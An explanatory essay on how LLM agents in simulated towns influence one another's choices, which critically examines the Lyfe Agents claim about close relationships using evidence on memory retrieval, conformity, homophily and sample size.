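# Social influence between LLM agents and the role of close relationships

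## What does it mean for one LLM agent to influence another?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and generates words that plausibly follow. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model a role, a memory and a set of possible actions, and uses it to decide what to say and do. Researchers place several agents in a shared setting, such as a simulated town or school, let them talk, and look at what each one does afterwards. Social influence is a change in an agent's choice or opinion caused by other agents.

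Some researchers study influence between LLM agents because they hope to use agents as stand-ins for people when testing theories of social life. Others want groups of agents to make decisions together and need to know what sways them. An early claim relevant to both aims comes from *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023), which concluded from a simulation of students choosing a school club that close relationships strongly shape agents' choices, beyond the effect of spreading information. Judging this claim requires some idea of how one agent's remark can affect another agent's decision.

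### From a remark to a choice

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues described what is probably the best-known design. They built a small town called Smallville and put 25 agents in it. Each agent starts from a persona, a written description of its character, history and relationships. John Lin's persona makes him a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and talks local politics with his friend Tom Moreno. The program splits the persona at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's memories. As the simulation runs, it adds timestamped sentences about what John does, sees and hears.

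The memory soon holds more than a prompt can, so the program has to select. It gives every record a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to between 0 and 1. Recency decays by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record. The model rates the importance of each new record from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how similar in meaning the record is to the current situation. The prompt includes the highest-scoring records that fit.

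Suppose Mara, an agent in such a town, can go to the market or the lake on Saturday. On Thursday another agent, Jonas, tells her that the lake is quiet in the mornings, and the program records this in her memory. On Saturday the program searches her memory for anything relevant to her plans, and Jonas's remark scores well because it is recent and concerns the lake. The program adds the remark to the prompt next to older lines from her persona, such as "Mara dislikes crowds" and "Jonas is Mara's best friend". The model generates a sentence in which Mara walks to the lake, and the program moves her there.

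The friendship in this example is a line of text, like the remark. Smallville's program is designed to search for such lines. When John notices his son walking in the garden, the program searches John's memory with a question about his relationship to Eddy and puts a summary of the results in the prompt: Eddy is his son and is composing a piece for a class. The model then has John ask about the music. Park and colleagues caution that they use verbs like "ask" and "remember" as shorthand, not to suggest human-like agency.

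Nothing in this process alters the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's loop as two equations, here without the terms for feedback and reward:

a<sub>t</sub> = π<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, R(M<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), g<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t+1</sub> = U(M<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

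At step t, the agent receives an input x, retrieves (R) what is relevant from its memory M, and produces an action a in light of its goals g. An update rule U then revises the memory. The model is π, and its weights θ have no time index because conversations don't change them in this kind of agent. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory like M nonparametric, in contrast to parametric memory, which resides in the model's weights or other internal states.

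So when Jonas influences Mara, an unchanged model is responding to a changed prompt. Researchers can read the memory, delete Jonas's line and run Saturday again, which they can't do with people. But in Smallville, GPT-3.5 generated the words of all 25 agents, and two agents may agree only because the same model tends to produce the same opinion in both.

### Knowing about an option and preferring it

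The easiest thing to measure in a simulated town is information diffusion, the spread of a fact from agent to agent. Park and colleagues planted two facts, each in one agent's memory: Sam Moore was running for mayor, and Isabella Rodriguez was planning a Valentine's Day party at the café. Because they had planted the facts themselves, they knew that one agent in 25, or 4%, held each fact at the start. After two days of game time, they asked all 25 agents whether they knew of a party and who was running for mayor. When an agent said it knew, they searched its memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, to check that the model hadn't made the answer up.

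By the end, eight agents (32%) knew of the candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew of the party, and each of these answers could be traced to a conversation. The researchers did interview the agents both before and after the simulation about whether they knew of each other. The share of pairs who did rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from roughly 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Six of the 453 answers about acquaintance were made up. These figures come from one simulation with a 2023 model and are now mainly of historical interest, though the procedure remains more useful.

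An interview measures what an agent can report when asked, which may be less than what it has heard. The agent Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy but said in an interview that he had not been following the election closely. Another agent, Tom Moreno, recalled that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but was unsure whether there was a party. In both cases, the retrieval step had missed the relevant record.

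Even if the agents remembered everything they were told, we could not tell from this what they wanted. Tom knew that Sam was running for office, but told Isabella that he disliked Sam. Twelve agents were invited to the party and would all count equally as informed, but five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had a conflict (Rajiv was busy with an upcoming show), and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

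Information and preferences also differ in where they can come from, which matters more for the design of experiments. Isabella's party existed only in her memory at the start, so any other agent who knew of it must have learned of it from her, directly or through others. A preference can have several sources. The model may generate Mara's liking for the lake from her persona, from habits it acquired in training, or even from the order in which the prompt lists the options. To show that Jonas influenced her, an experimenter has to know what Mara would have chosen without him. This takes many runs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If she went to the lake in 50 of 100 runs without his remark and in 70 of 100 with it, the remark would account for a shift of about 20 percentage points.

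In Smallville, one agent's preferences appeared to shift. Other agents kept suggesting additions to Isabella's party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These did not fit her persona, but she rarely said no, and when later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, the stage of training that makes a model follow requests, had made their agents too cooperative. If they were right, Isabella's preferences might have shifted in the same way no matter who made the suggestions.

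### Taking others' word and fitting in with them

Psychologists studying human conformity in the 1950s faced a similar problem, because people adopt others' answers for more than one reason. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard proposed the distinction that researchers still use. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect, in order to win their approval or avoid their ridicule. A person may voice a group's view without believing it, or believe an opponent they don't want to please. A measuring instrument that contradicts our eyes can also exert informational influence, but hardly any normative influence.

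To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard asked students to match the lengths of lines after seeing the supposed answers of three others, which were wrong 24 times. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. They went along with the wrong answers 5.92 times on average. In another, Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions and buttons but told the students that they were a team, and that the teams with the fewest errors would win theater tickets. The average rose to 12.47, although the lines were no harder to match and the others were no better informed. Seven of the fifteen team members spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. With only 13 and 15 students in the two conditions, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is large.

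*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction in six LLMs. The prompt placed the model in a meeting voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. It gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that other participants favored the other. The experiments varied one sentence of the prompt at a time. Four of the six models went along with the others more often when the ballot was public rather than secret. Five conformed more often when the prompt described the others as having inspected the room's wall color and lighting. Four also conformed more to regular teammates than to temporary collaborators they would not meet again; a fifth already conformed every time, so its rate could not increase.

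The public ballot is the clearest of these tests, because whether a vote is public has no bearing on which fruit suits the room. The sentence about teammates is harder to classify. Deutsch and Gerard observed that people also generally find members of their own group more trustworthy, because they have experience of their reliability and confidence in their motives. A long-standing colleague may therefore be influential both as a source of evidence and as someone to stay on good terms with. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but three of the models ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt, so the repetitions provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

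A model in such a test has no standing in the group to lose. "Normative" here describes the kind of sentence that changes the model's output, whether or not anything like a wish for acceptance causes the change. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes another test, in which a model's private evidence and the evidence from others exactly cancel out. The models followed their private evidence more often than not in an investment task with little uncertainty, but tended to follow the others' evidence in a legal task with high uncertainty. The second result is consistent with normative influence, but a model that overrated the others' evidence would produce it too.

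### What comes with a friend

Friends often make similar choices without either having influenced the other, because of what sociologists call homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, define it as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones. They also describe a research tradition that took the resemblance between young people and their friends as evidence of peer influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with that inference using two friends who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, or the two might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills might lead both of them to jump. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if nobody has recorded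 the trait behind both the friendship and the behavior, observation alone cannot distinguish influence from homophily without strong further assumptions.

*The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) describes a very large Facebook experiment that randomly hid certain links that friends had shared from some users' news feeds. Among users who saw a link, those who had received three comments from the friend who shared it were 2.83 times as likely to share it themselves as those who had received none. Among users from whom the link was hidden, those with three comments were 3.84 times as likely to share it as those with none. Some of these users may have heard of the link by email or in person, so homophily may not explain all of that figure. Still, closeness predicted matching behavior where the feed could not have caused it. Closeness also predicted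 influence, since seeing a link raised the chance of sharing it by more percentage points when it came from a closer friend.

In a simulation, homophily can come from the person who writes the personas. If Mara and Jonas are both written to love swimming, she may well go to the lake even if they never talk. We can check this with a run in which they never do. If she goes more often in runs where they talk, Jonas has influenced her. But we do not yet know whether their friendship mattered, because a conversation with a friend combines more contact, different content, a particular speaker and a relationship.

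Contact is the easiest to overlook. If Jonas talks to Mara ten times and a stranger talks to her once, Jonas has ten chances to leave a line about the lake in her memory, and each line may later be included in her prompt. In the simulation by Kaiya and colleagues, agents hear only those near them, so the company an agent keeps determines its exposure, meaning what it has heard, from whom and how often. But frequent contact is not the same as closeness. When Park and colleagues asked the agent Klaus to choose someone to spend an hour with, a version that had only raw observations picked the dormitory neighbor he passed most often. A version that also stored conclusions drawn from those observations picked Maria, who shared his enthusiasm for research.

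A friend may also say different things than a stranger would. Smallville's program generates each remark from the speaker's memories of the listener. Jonas, who knows that Mara dislikes crowds, tells her that the lake is quiet, whereas a stranger might only say that it is nice. Mara could find the better argument persuasive no matter who made it. The speaker's identity can also add to the influence. If Jonas is the lifeguard, everyone in town ought to take his opinion of the lake more seriously, whether or not they are his friends.

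The remaining factor is the relationship itself, the line that calls Jonas Mara's best friend. To find its effect, an experimenter would change only "best friend" to "stranger" and keep the wording of the remark, the number of times Mara hears it, and Jonas's job the same. A difference in her choices would then be due to the relationship, but it could arise in two ways. The model might rate a friend's remark as more important when the program stores it, which makes the program more likely to retrieve it on Saturday. Or the model might respond differently to the same remark once it is in the prompt. The experimenter can isolate this second effect by writing the remark directly into the prompt.

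## What happened when simulated students chose a school club?

The Activity Fair is one of three scenarios in which Kaiya and colleagues tested a new design for LLM agents. Eight simulated high school students spend time together in a virtual town, and an interviewer then asks each of them which club they want to join. Some students ended up favoring the same club as a friend or a crush, and the researchers based their claim about close relationships on this. But they never ran the simulation without the friendships, so the claim depends on comparing students who also differed in other ways.

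### Eight students and two new clubs

Each agent has a goal (a sentence describing what motivates it) and a long-term memory that initially holds its backstory. Lorenzo's goal is to start an anime club, and Julian's is to start a soccer club. The other six students aren't trying to start a club, but some have preferences in their backstories. Arjun likes anime. Yi doesn't know much about anime, but she has a crush on Arjun and knows what he likes. Fatima likes music and is Yi's best friend. Aaliyah has no clear preference for any club. Neither Fatima's memory nor Aaliyah's mentions anime or soccer.

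As in Smallville, a friendship is a sentence that the program can retrieve. Some of these sentences may also give a student a reason to choose a particular club. Kaiya and colleagues write that a student could start with a leaning toward anime or soccer, or with an interest in joining a club because another student chose it. If a backstory says that a student wants to be in her friend's club, and she later picks that club, the model has followed a description of her character. Her choice depends on her friend's, but the researchers wrote that dependence into her backstory before the students had any conversations.

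The students live in SakuraMachi, a 3D town with a library, a hotel and a ramen shop. They can walk to a place or a person, and they can talk. Everyone nearby hears what they say, whereas conversations in Smallville were one-on-one. Lorenzo can pitch his club to a group, and if Fatima is standing next to Yi, she hears what people say to Yi.

### How the agents remember a conversation

Kaiya and colleagues wanted agents that were cheap and fast enough to talk with human players in real time, so they used GPT-3.5 and called it as rarely as they could. They estimated that one agent cost about $0.50 per hour of real time, compared with $25 for an agent in Smallville. To save calls, an agent chooses a broad activity, such as talking, and continues it until a timer runs out or the conversation becomes repetitive. Agents with this design talked for about 70 seconds at a stretch, compared with about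 24 seconds for agents that chose an activity at every step.

Suppose Lorenzo tells Yi and Fatima about his anime club. His remark first enters Fatima's working memory, which holds only the latest four or five items. A separate process, the self-monitor, has the model rewrite a short first-person summary of what has been happening to Fatima, emphasizing anything new or relevant to her goal. The program puts this summary, her goal, and some retrieved memories in the prompt that produces her next words. It also occasionally splits up the summaries and stores the pieces in her recent memory. When recent memory is full, the program groups similar pieces, has the model condense each group into one description, and moves the descriptions into long-term memory.

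Both recent and long-term memory are subject to forgetting. The program represents each record as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

When a new record comes in, the program deletes any old record whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Kaiya and colleagues call the whole method Summarize-and-Forget memory.

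In SakuraMachi, nearly identical records replace one another, whereas ten similar remarks in Smallville leave ten records. A friend who keeps repeating herself therefore does not fill up the memory in SakuraMachi, although her repetition may still keep her subject in the summary.

Repeated summarizing can also confuse who said or did what. In the murder mystery, another scenario in the same paper, the first summary for a hotel manager named Marta mentions a fight between the victim and Richard. After 35 updates, her summary calls it "our fight". A similar error in the Activity Fair could leave Fatima remembering the anime club but not Yi's interest in it, and their friendship could then hardly affect her interview answer.

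### What the students answered

The researchers interviewed the students before and after the simulation. To prepare an agent for an interview, the program picked the 15 memories most relevant to the question, and the model wrote a new summary from them. The interviewer then asked, "If you had to choose, which club do you want to join?" The experiment measured stated preferences, since the students did not join any clubs.

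The researchers sorted the answers into "anime club", "soccer club" and "indecisive". "Indecisive" covered any answer that did not clearly choose one of the two new clubs, including a wish to join both or some other club. They interviewed each student three times before the simulation and three times after each of its six runs, resetting the agent between interviews. Each student therefore gave three answers beforehand and 18 afterwards.

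| Student | Starting point | Answers after the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenzo | Wants to start an anime club | Anime in 14 of 18 (0.78) |
| Julian | Wants to start a soccer club | Soccer in 16 of 18 (0.89) |
| Yi | Has a crush on Arjun, who likes anime | Anime in about 60% |
| Fatima | Likes music; Yi's best friend | Anime in 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Aaliyah | No clear preference | Anime in 4 of 18 (22%) |

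The two founders mostly stayed loyal to their clubs. Kaiya and colleagues base their claim about relationships on Yi, Fatima and Aaliyah. Yi is the least clear case because her memory linked anime to Arjun from the start. Her 60% reflects her backstory as well as anything she heard, and only a change from her earlier answers could count as influence. Fatima and Aaliyah make a better comparison because both gave only indecisive answers before the simulation.

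The simulation seems to have changed Aaliyah's preferences too, even though she chose anime in only 22% of her later interviews. The researchers report that she and Fatima each chose one of the two new clubs in more than half of those interviews. For Aaliyah, that means at least ten answers out of 18. Only four were for anime, so at least six were for soccer, Julian's club. The question is therefore why Fatima leaned toward anime and Aaliyah did not.

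### Measuring whether two students match

Kaiya and colleagues also computed an affinity score for each pair of students, which is the probability that the two would join the same club. Within one run, they treated a student's three answers as probabilities and the two students' choices as independent:

affinity(A, B) = P<sub>A</sub>(anime) × P<sub>B</sub>(anime) + P<sub>A</sub>(soccer) × P<sub>B</sub>(soccer)

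Suppose student A answers "anime" twice and "soccer" once, while student B answers "anime" once, "soccer" once, and is indecisive once. The probability that they both join the anime club is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the probability that they both join the soccer club is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Their affinity in that run is the sum of these, 1/3. The researchers then combined the scores from the six runs.

Lorenzo, Arjun, Yi and Fatima had relatively high scores with one another. The researchers found this sensible, given the ties between Arjun, Yi and Fatima and Arjun's interest in anime. But students can also match because they all like a popular club. Based on the overall percentages, if the students chose independently, Fatima and Yi would both pick anime about 0.56 × 0.60 = 34% of the time, and Fatima and Lorenzo about 0.56 × 0.78 = 44%. On anime alone, then, we should expect Fatima to match Lorenzo,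 the club's founder, more often than she matches Yi, her best friend, because Lorenzo chooses anime more often than Yi does.

A better test of the friendship would compare Yi's answers in one run with Fatima's answers in another. The two cannot influence each other across separate runs, so any match would come from their general tendencies. For example, each girl might always pick anime in three of the runs and soccer in the other three. Their average affinity would be 1 if they picked anime in the same runs and about 1/2 if their choices were unrelated. Someone who expected zero might mistake that 1/2 for a sign of friendship. Even a higher score within runs than across runs would not show that friendship was the cause, because Lorenzo might have talked to both girls in some runs and to neither in others.

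### Following a piece of testimony

The murder mystery shows in more detail how information moves. Francesco has killed his rival, a businessman named Ahmed, and a chef named Dmitri saw him leave the scene with a bloody knife. There are reasons to doubt Dmitri, who was Ahmed's romantic rival, and Francesco tries to deflect suspicion. After nine agents had talked for 15 minutes, the police officer still named Francesco as the main suspect more than 60% of the time.

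Here Kaiya and colleagues checked whether each agent had received Dmitri's testimony, whether the program had stored it in the agent's memory, and whether the agent retrieved it when interviewed. The testimony could get lost at any of these stages. Agents who did acquire it changed their minds and named Francesco in their interviews, so in this scenario the researchers could connect a change of opinion to a particular piece of evidence.

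They report no such trace for the Activity Fair, where it would have been very useful. Suppose Fatima and Aaliyah are equally easy to persuade, and each chooses the anime club in 70% of the cases in which she remembers hearing about it. If Fatima remembers it in 80% of cases and Aaliyah in 32%, they will choose the club 56% and 22% of the time, as in the experiment. The entire gap in this invented example comes from information diffusion. To show that relationships matter beyond that, one would at least have to compare students who had heard and remembered the same things.

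In a harder version of the mystery, Dmitri only sees Francesco hurry out of the hotel late at night. Dmitri named Francesco in every interview before the simulation but in only two-thirds of them afterwards, although he was the one with the evidence. Other agents may have talked him out of it, or the program may have stopped retrieving what he saw, so a change in an agent's interview answers isn't necessarily due to persuasion.

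### Other reasons why Fatima might choose anime

The most direct way to test whether the friendship mattered would be to rerun the simulation without the line about it, or with Aaliyah instead of Fatima as Yi's best friend. Without such runs, any other difference between the two students could explain the gap. For example, Fatima likes music, and GPT-3.5 may associate music with anime more than with soccer. In the researchers' comparison, the effect of that association would look like Yi's influence.

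Kaiya and colleagues also did not equalize how much the students heard about each club. Fatima may have sought out her best friend, Yi, and heard a lot about anime while with her, but found it no more convincing from Yi than from anyone else. That would be an effect of the relationship, but it would differ from being "preferentially influenced" by people she is close to, which is how the researchers describe their finding.

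Another problem is that the researchers counted occasional answers like "I want to join the club that Yi is in" as indecisive, although they clearly express social influence. If Fatima gave this answer before the simulation, she would have looked undecided when she had already decided to follow Yi and only needed to find out which club Yi would join. Her later switch to "anime club" would then reflect her existing preference and what she had learned about Yi's choice. A firm wish to join a music club would also have counted as indecisive.

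Finally, an agent's own statements can change its later answers. Lorenzo is a likely example. Before the simulation, he chose the anime club in one interview out of three, and many of his answers were about a "Sakuramachi club", which apparently came from other cultural interests in his backstory. Afterwards, he chose anime in 14 out of 18 interviews. He was the one recruiting for the club, so others are unlikely to have talked him into it. It seems more plausible that his own recruiting filled his memory with anime.

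In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss a budget and measured how much their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed. In the first of two scenarios, the answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits, after 30 rounds of conversation, compared with 1.45 after each agent spent 30 rounds writing to itself and 0.76 after the agents only read their instructions. Writing alone thus produced about three-quarters of the increase over reading the instructions, and with so few runs, the remaining difference between conversation and writing alone could be due to chance. The second scenario gave nearly the same result.

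The finding means that a before-and-after comparison can overstate how much agents influence one another. However, it comes from a personality questionnaire rather than a choice between clubs, and Fatima would not learn from writing to herself that Lorenzo was starting a club. A good control for the Activity Fair would let each student generate as much text as usual but hear nothing from the others.

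### Eighteen interviews from six runs

Even if we ignore all of these problems, the sample is small. Fatima chose anime in 10 of 18 interviews and Aaliyah in 4 of 18. If the 14 anime answers had fallen among the 36 interviews at random, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.09 (Fisher's exact test). That is suggestive but above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

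That calculation wrongly treats all 36 interviews as independent. Fatima's three interviews after a given run all draw on the same conversations, so if Lorenzo spent that run with her, all three answers will reflect it. Counting such answers separately is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation in which a million data packets come from a single run, which gives the researcher one experimental unit observed a million times.

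How much this matters depends on how strongly the answers from one run resemble one another. If their correlation is ρ, then 18 interviews in groups of three are worth about

18 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, the full 18 count. With perfect correlation, only six do.

The harder murder mystery gives some idea of what ρ can be. Marta accused Francesco in 33.3% of her interviews after the simulation, with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points between runs. With that average, the standard deviation can be that large only if she gave the same verdict in all three interviews within each run. The same is true of the police officer, Dmitri and Yi. So for four of the eight agents, the second and third interviews added no information about whom they would accuse after another run.

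Opinions about clubs may be less fixed than opinions about a murderer. Fatima gave ten anime answers and Aaliyah gave four. Neither number is a multiple of three, so each student's answers must have varied within at least one run. But if their answers were nearly unanimous within runs, Fatima would have chosen anime in about three of six runs and Aaliyah in about one. Fisher's test would then give a p-value of 0.55, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

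The two students also took part in the same six runs, so they may have heard the same speeches or affected each other. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers should count each group of interacting agents as one observation. By that standard, the Activity Fair has six observations. That was not unusually few at the time. Smallville's results came from one simulation, and *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which repeated its own simulation of an online forum 30 times, calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work.

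How many runs would be enough? Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, whose average is p̄:

n = [z<sub>1−α/2</sub> √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z<sub>1−β</sub> √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Here n is the number of independent observations in each condition. The first z-value is 1.96 for a significance threshold of 0.05, and the second is 0.842 for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

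Imagine an experiment in which Fatima is Yi's best friend in one set of runs and a stranger to her in another. Assume that she would choose anime 56% of the time as a friend and 22% of the time, like Aaliyah, as a stranger. Then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.39 × 0.61) + 0.842 × √(0.56 × 0.44 + 0.22 × 0.78)]² / 0.34² ≈ 31

With six runs with the friendship and six without it, Fisher's test would detect a difference of this size only about 5% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 31 runs in each condition, counting one answer per run.

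Even 31 runs per condition may be too few, because the calculation assumes that the friendship accounts for the entire gap between Fatima and Aaliyah. If it accounted for half the gap, Fatima would choose anime 39% of the time without the friendship, and the same formula would require about 134 runs per condition. Averaging several interviews from each run would reduce these numbers somewhat, unless the answers within a run were always the same.

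More runs would also use the same eight students. They could establish that this friendship affects Fatima, but a claim about agents in general needs other friendships between other characters. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which examines how opinions converge in groups of LLM agents, compared 36 combinations of model, topic and starting population, but used only three sets of starting populations. It therefore warns that combinations with the same population are not independent replications.

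How researchers describe a character can also affect the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same strategic character in plain prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. With GPT-5.2 and 30 runs per condition, the format alone changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change of format shifted another model's rate by only one point. The Activity Fair used one model and one set of backstories, so we cannot tell whether Fatima would still lean toward anime if the researchers had described her friendship in different words.

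### What the experiment still supports

The Activity Fair gives fairly good evidence that agents can acquire preferences from one another. Fatima's and Aaliyah's memories initially didn't mention anime or soccer, and neither student chose either club in three interviews. After the simulation, both chose one of them more than half the time. Three interviews are a small baseline, but the founders' recruiting is the obvious explanation. The students also did not all end up with the same preference, even though the same model generated all of their words, so their backstories and who they spent time with evidently made some difference.

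Fatima's answers are what we would expect if agents pay special attention to friends, but also if she had merely heard more about anime or had started out intending to follow Yi. The experiment gives little reason to prefer one of these explanations, and it had too few runs to show whether Fatima and Aaliyah differed consistently at all.

Comparing runs with and without the friendship would be inexpensive. The murder mystery took 15 minutes per run. If the Activity Fair took as long, eight agents at $0.50 an hour each would cost $1 per run, so 31 runs with the friendship and 31 without it would cost $62. Recording who heard whom in each run would help show whether a friend had more influence or was just heard more often.

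## Do other experiments find that closeness changes what agents say and choose?

The Activity Fair did not show whether Fatima followed her best friend or had simply heard more about anime. In other experiments, agents clearly respond to what their friends say, and there is some evidence that closeness changes how they talk. But none of this section's experiments on choices compared the same words from a friend and from a stranger.

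### What makes one agent call another close

Kaiya and colleagues wrote the friendships of the Activity Fair into the students' memories, but agents can also form a view of each other by talking. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) tested whether agents with similar values would rate each other as closer after a conversation. They took the values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and tradition, in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The ten values also form four broader groups.

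Each agent's prompt described it as a person who attaches extreme importance to one value. To check that models would follow such an instruction, the researchers had them rate how well 40 short portraits of people described them. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and computed

control score = average rating of portraits that express the assigned value − average rating of the others

Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.82 in English with the best prompt, compared with 0.68 for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the main experiment used Gemini.

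In that experiment, two agents exchanged ten messages, either about their hobbies or about what to prioritize in a house they were going to share. Each agent then received the transcript and rated the other. It rated closeness by choosing one of seven drawings of two circles that overlap to different degrees. The experiment ran all 55 pairings of the ten values ten times per topic in both English and Japanese, for a total of 2,200 conversations.

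After talking about hobbies in English, agents with identical values rated their closeness at 5.9 out of 7 on average, while agents with values from opposing groups rated it at 2.3. Average trust was 3.7 out of 5 for identical pairs and 1.7 for opposing pairs. In Japanese, similarity hardly affected closeness. Identical pairs averaged 5.9, opposing pairs 5.6, and pairs with intermediate similarity 5.4. Sakamoto and colleagues relate the high Japanese ratings to a culture that emphasizes harmony. Whatever the reason, the same model with the same assigned values gave different ratings in a different language, so part of the apparent closeness comes from how the model tends to answer.

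The topic also affected the closeness ratings, which in English averaged 3.8 after conversations about hobbies and 5.4 after conversations about the house. The researchers interpret the second topic as a later stage of a relationship, in which people share their values. A simpler explanation is that the opening message mentioned "the house we're going to live in together", and the agents may have been rating the close relationship that this phrase implied.

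For research on influence, this experiment mainly shows that similarity can produce closeness. A researcher who lets friendships form this way and then counts matching choices faces the problem of homophily that Shalizi and Thomas described. The problem is easier to solve with agents than with people because the researcher can change the shared value in the prompt.

A high rating may also be a poor predictor of later behavior. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to a trust questionnaire with how easily another model could persuade them and how much they would invest with it. The correlations were either weak or strongly negative. An agent that reports feeling close to another might therefore be no more likely to follow its advice.

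### How closeness changes a conversation

*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), which extends the design of Smallville, manipulates closeness most directly. The program stores each agent's closeness to another as a number from 0 to 30. Below 5 means distant, 5 to 9 rather close, 10 to 14 close, and 15 or more very close. The program converts the number into a sentence, such as "John Lin is feeling close to Eddy Lin", which the model can use when it decides whether to talk and what to say. After a conversation, the model judges whether the agent enjoyed it, and the program raises or lowers the number by one.

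Wang and colleagues tested the effect of closeness by setting it to 0, 5, 10 or 15 for every pair of agents and looking at the first five conversations, before closeness could change much. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in three worlds. One contained John Lin and his son Eddy from Smallville, another contained three characters from the sitcom *Friends*, and the third contained three from *The Big Bang Theory*. The table shows the average number of turns in a conversation.

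| Starting closeness | Lin family | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant (0) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.33 |
| Rather close (5) | 7.25 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Close (10) | 6.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Very close (15) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

In all three worlds, conversations were longer at medium closeness than at either extreme. The researchers suggest that very close people feel less need for polite talk. The consistency is encouraging, but each number averages only about five conversations. The program also capped conversations at ten turns. The *Big Bang Theory* world's peak average was 9.8 turns, which over five conversations means that four reached the cap, so the true peak may be higher.

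The evidence on tone is much weaker. The model rated at least 88.9% of turns as positive at every level of closeness. In the two sitcom worlds, the share fell slightly as closeness rose, which the researchers compare to people praising close friends less because they no longer need to win them over. But wherever the share in these worlds was below 100%, the figure is consistent with a single turn that was not positive. For example, five conversations averaging 7.8 turns contain 39 turns, and the reported 97.4% corresponds to 38 of them. The Lins, by contrast, were least positive when distant and most positive when close.

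The transcripts suggest that closeness can change what an agent says. When Joey feels distant from Monica, he tells her that the food at her restaurant outing looked incredible and asks where he should take his next date. When he feels very close to her, he skips the compliment and asks about the food.

Close agents in the *Friends* world also took about 20% more turns than distant ones. So changing only the closeness number while letting the agents talk freely also changes how much they hear from each other. Wang and colleagues measured only the conversations, so we do not know whether any of this talk changed what the agents did afterward.

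### Who passes news to whom

Relationships can also determine which agents hear a piece of news. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, started with groups of five Smallville agents, run with GPT-4o mini. All five began on good terms in some simulations and on bad terms in others. The researchers then released a piece of news to one agent, to all five at once, or to one more agent in each round. The news could be gossip about other people, a public policy, a legal case, or something in which the agents had a stake. Over ten rounds, the agents could message each other, change their relationships, or invent a new acquaintance and write to that agent.

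Some effects of relationships in this simulation come directly from its code. The program assigns a weight to every incoming message and prompts the agent to pay attention to those with larger weights. A message gains a point if the agent has a positive or negative relationship with the sender and loses a point if the sender is unfamiliar. It gains another point if the sender is the agent's most frequent contact and loses one otherwise. Two further adjustments favor messages that seem to contain more new information. All else being equal, a message from a sender who meets both relationship conditions therefore scores four points higher than one from a stranger, on a scale from −4 to 4.

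Zhang and colleagues used the weights because their agents kept repeating themselves without them. The average similarity between one action and the next was 0.80 without the weights and 0.57 with them. But if the agents then listen to acquaintances more than to strangers, this tells us little about the model, because the weights already favor acquaintances. The weights also favor familiarity rather than closeness, since they give a friend and an enemy the same number of points.

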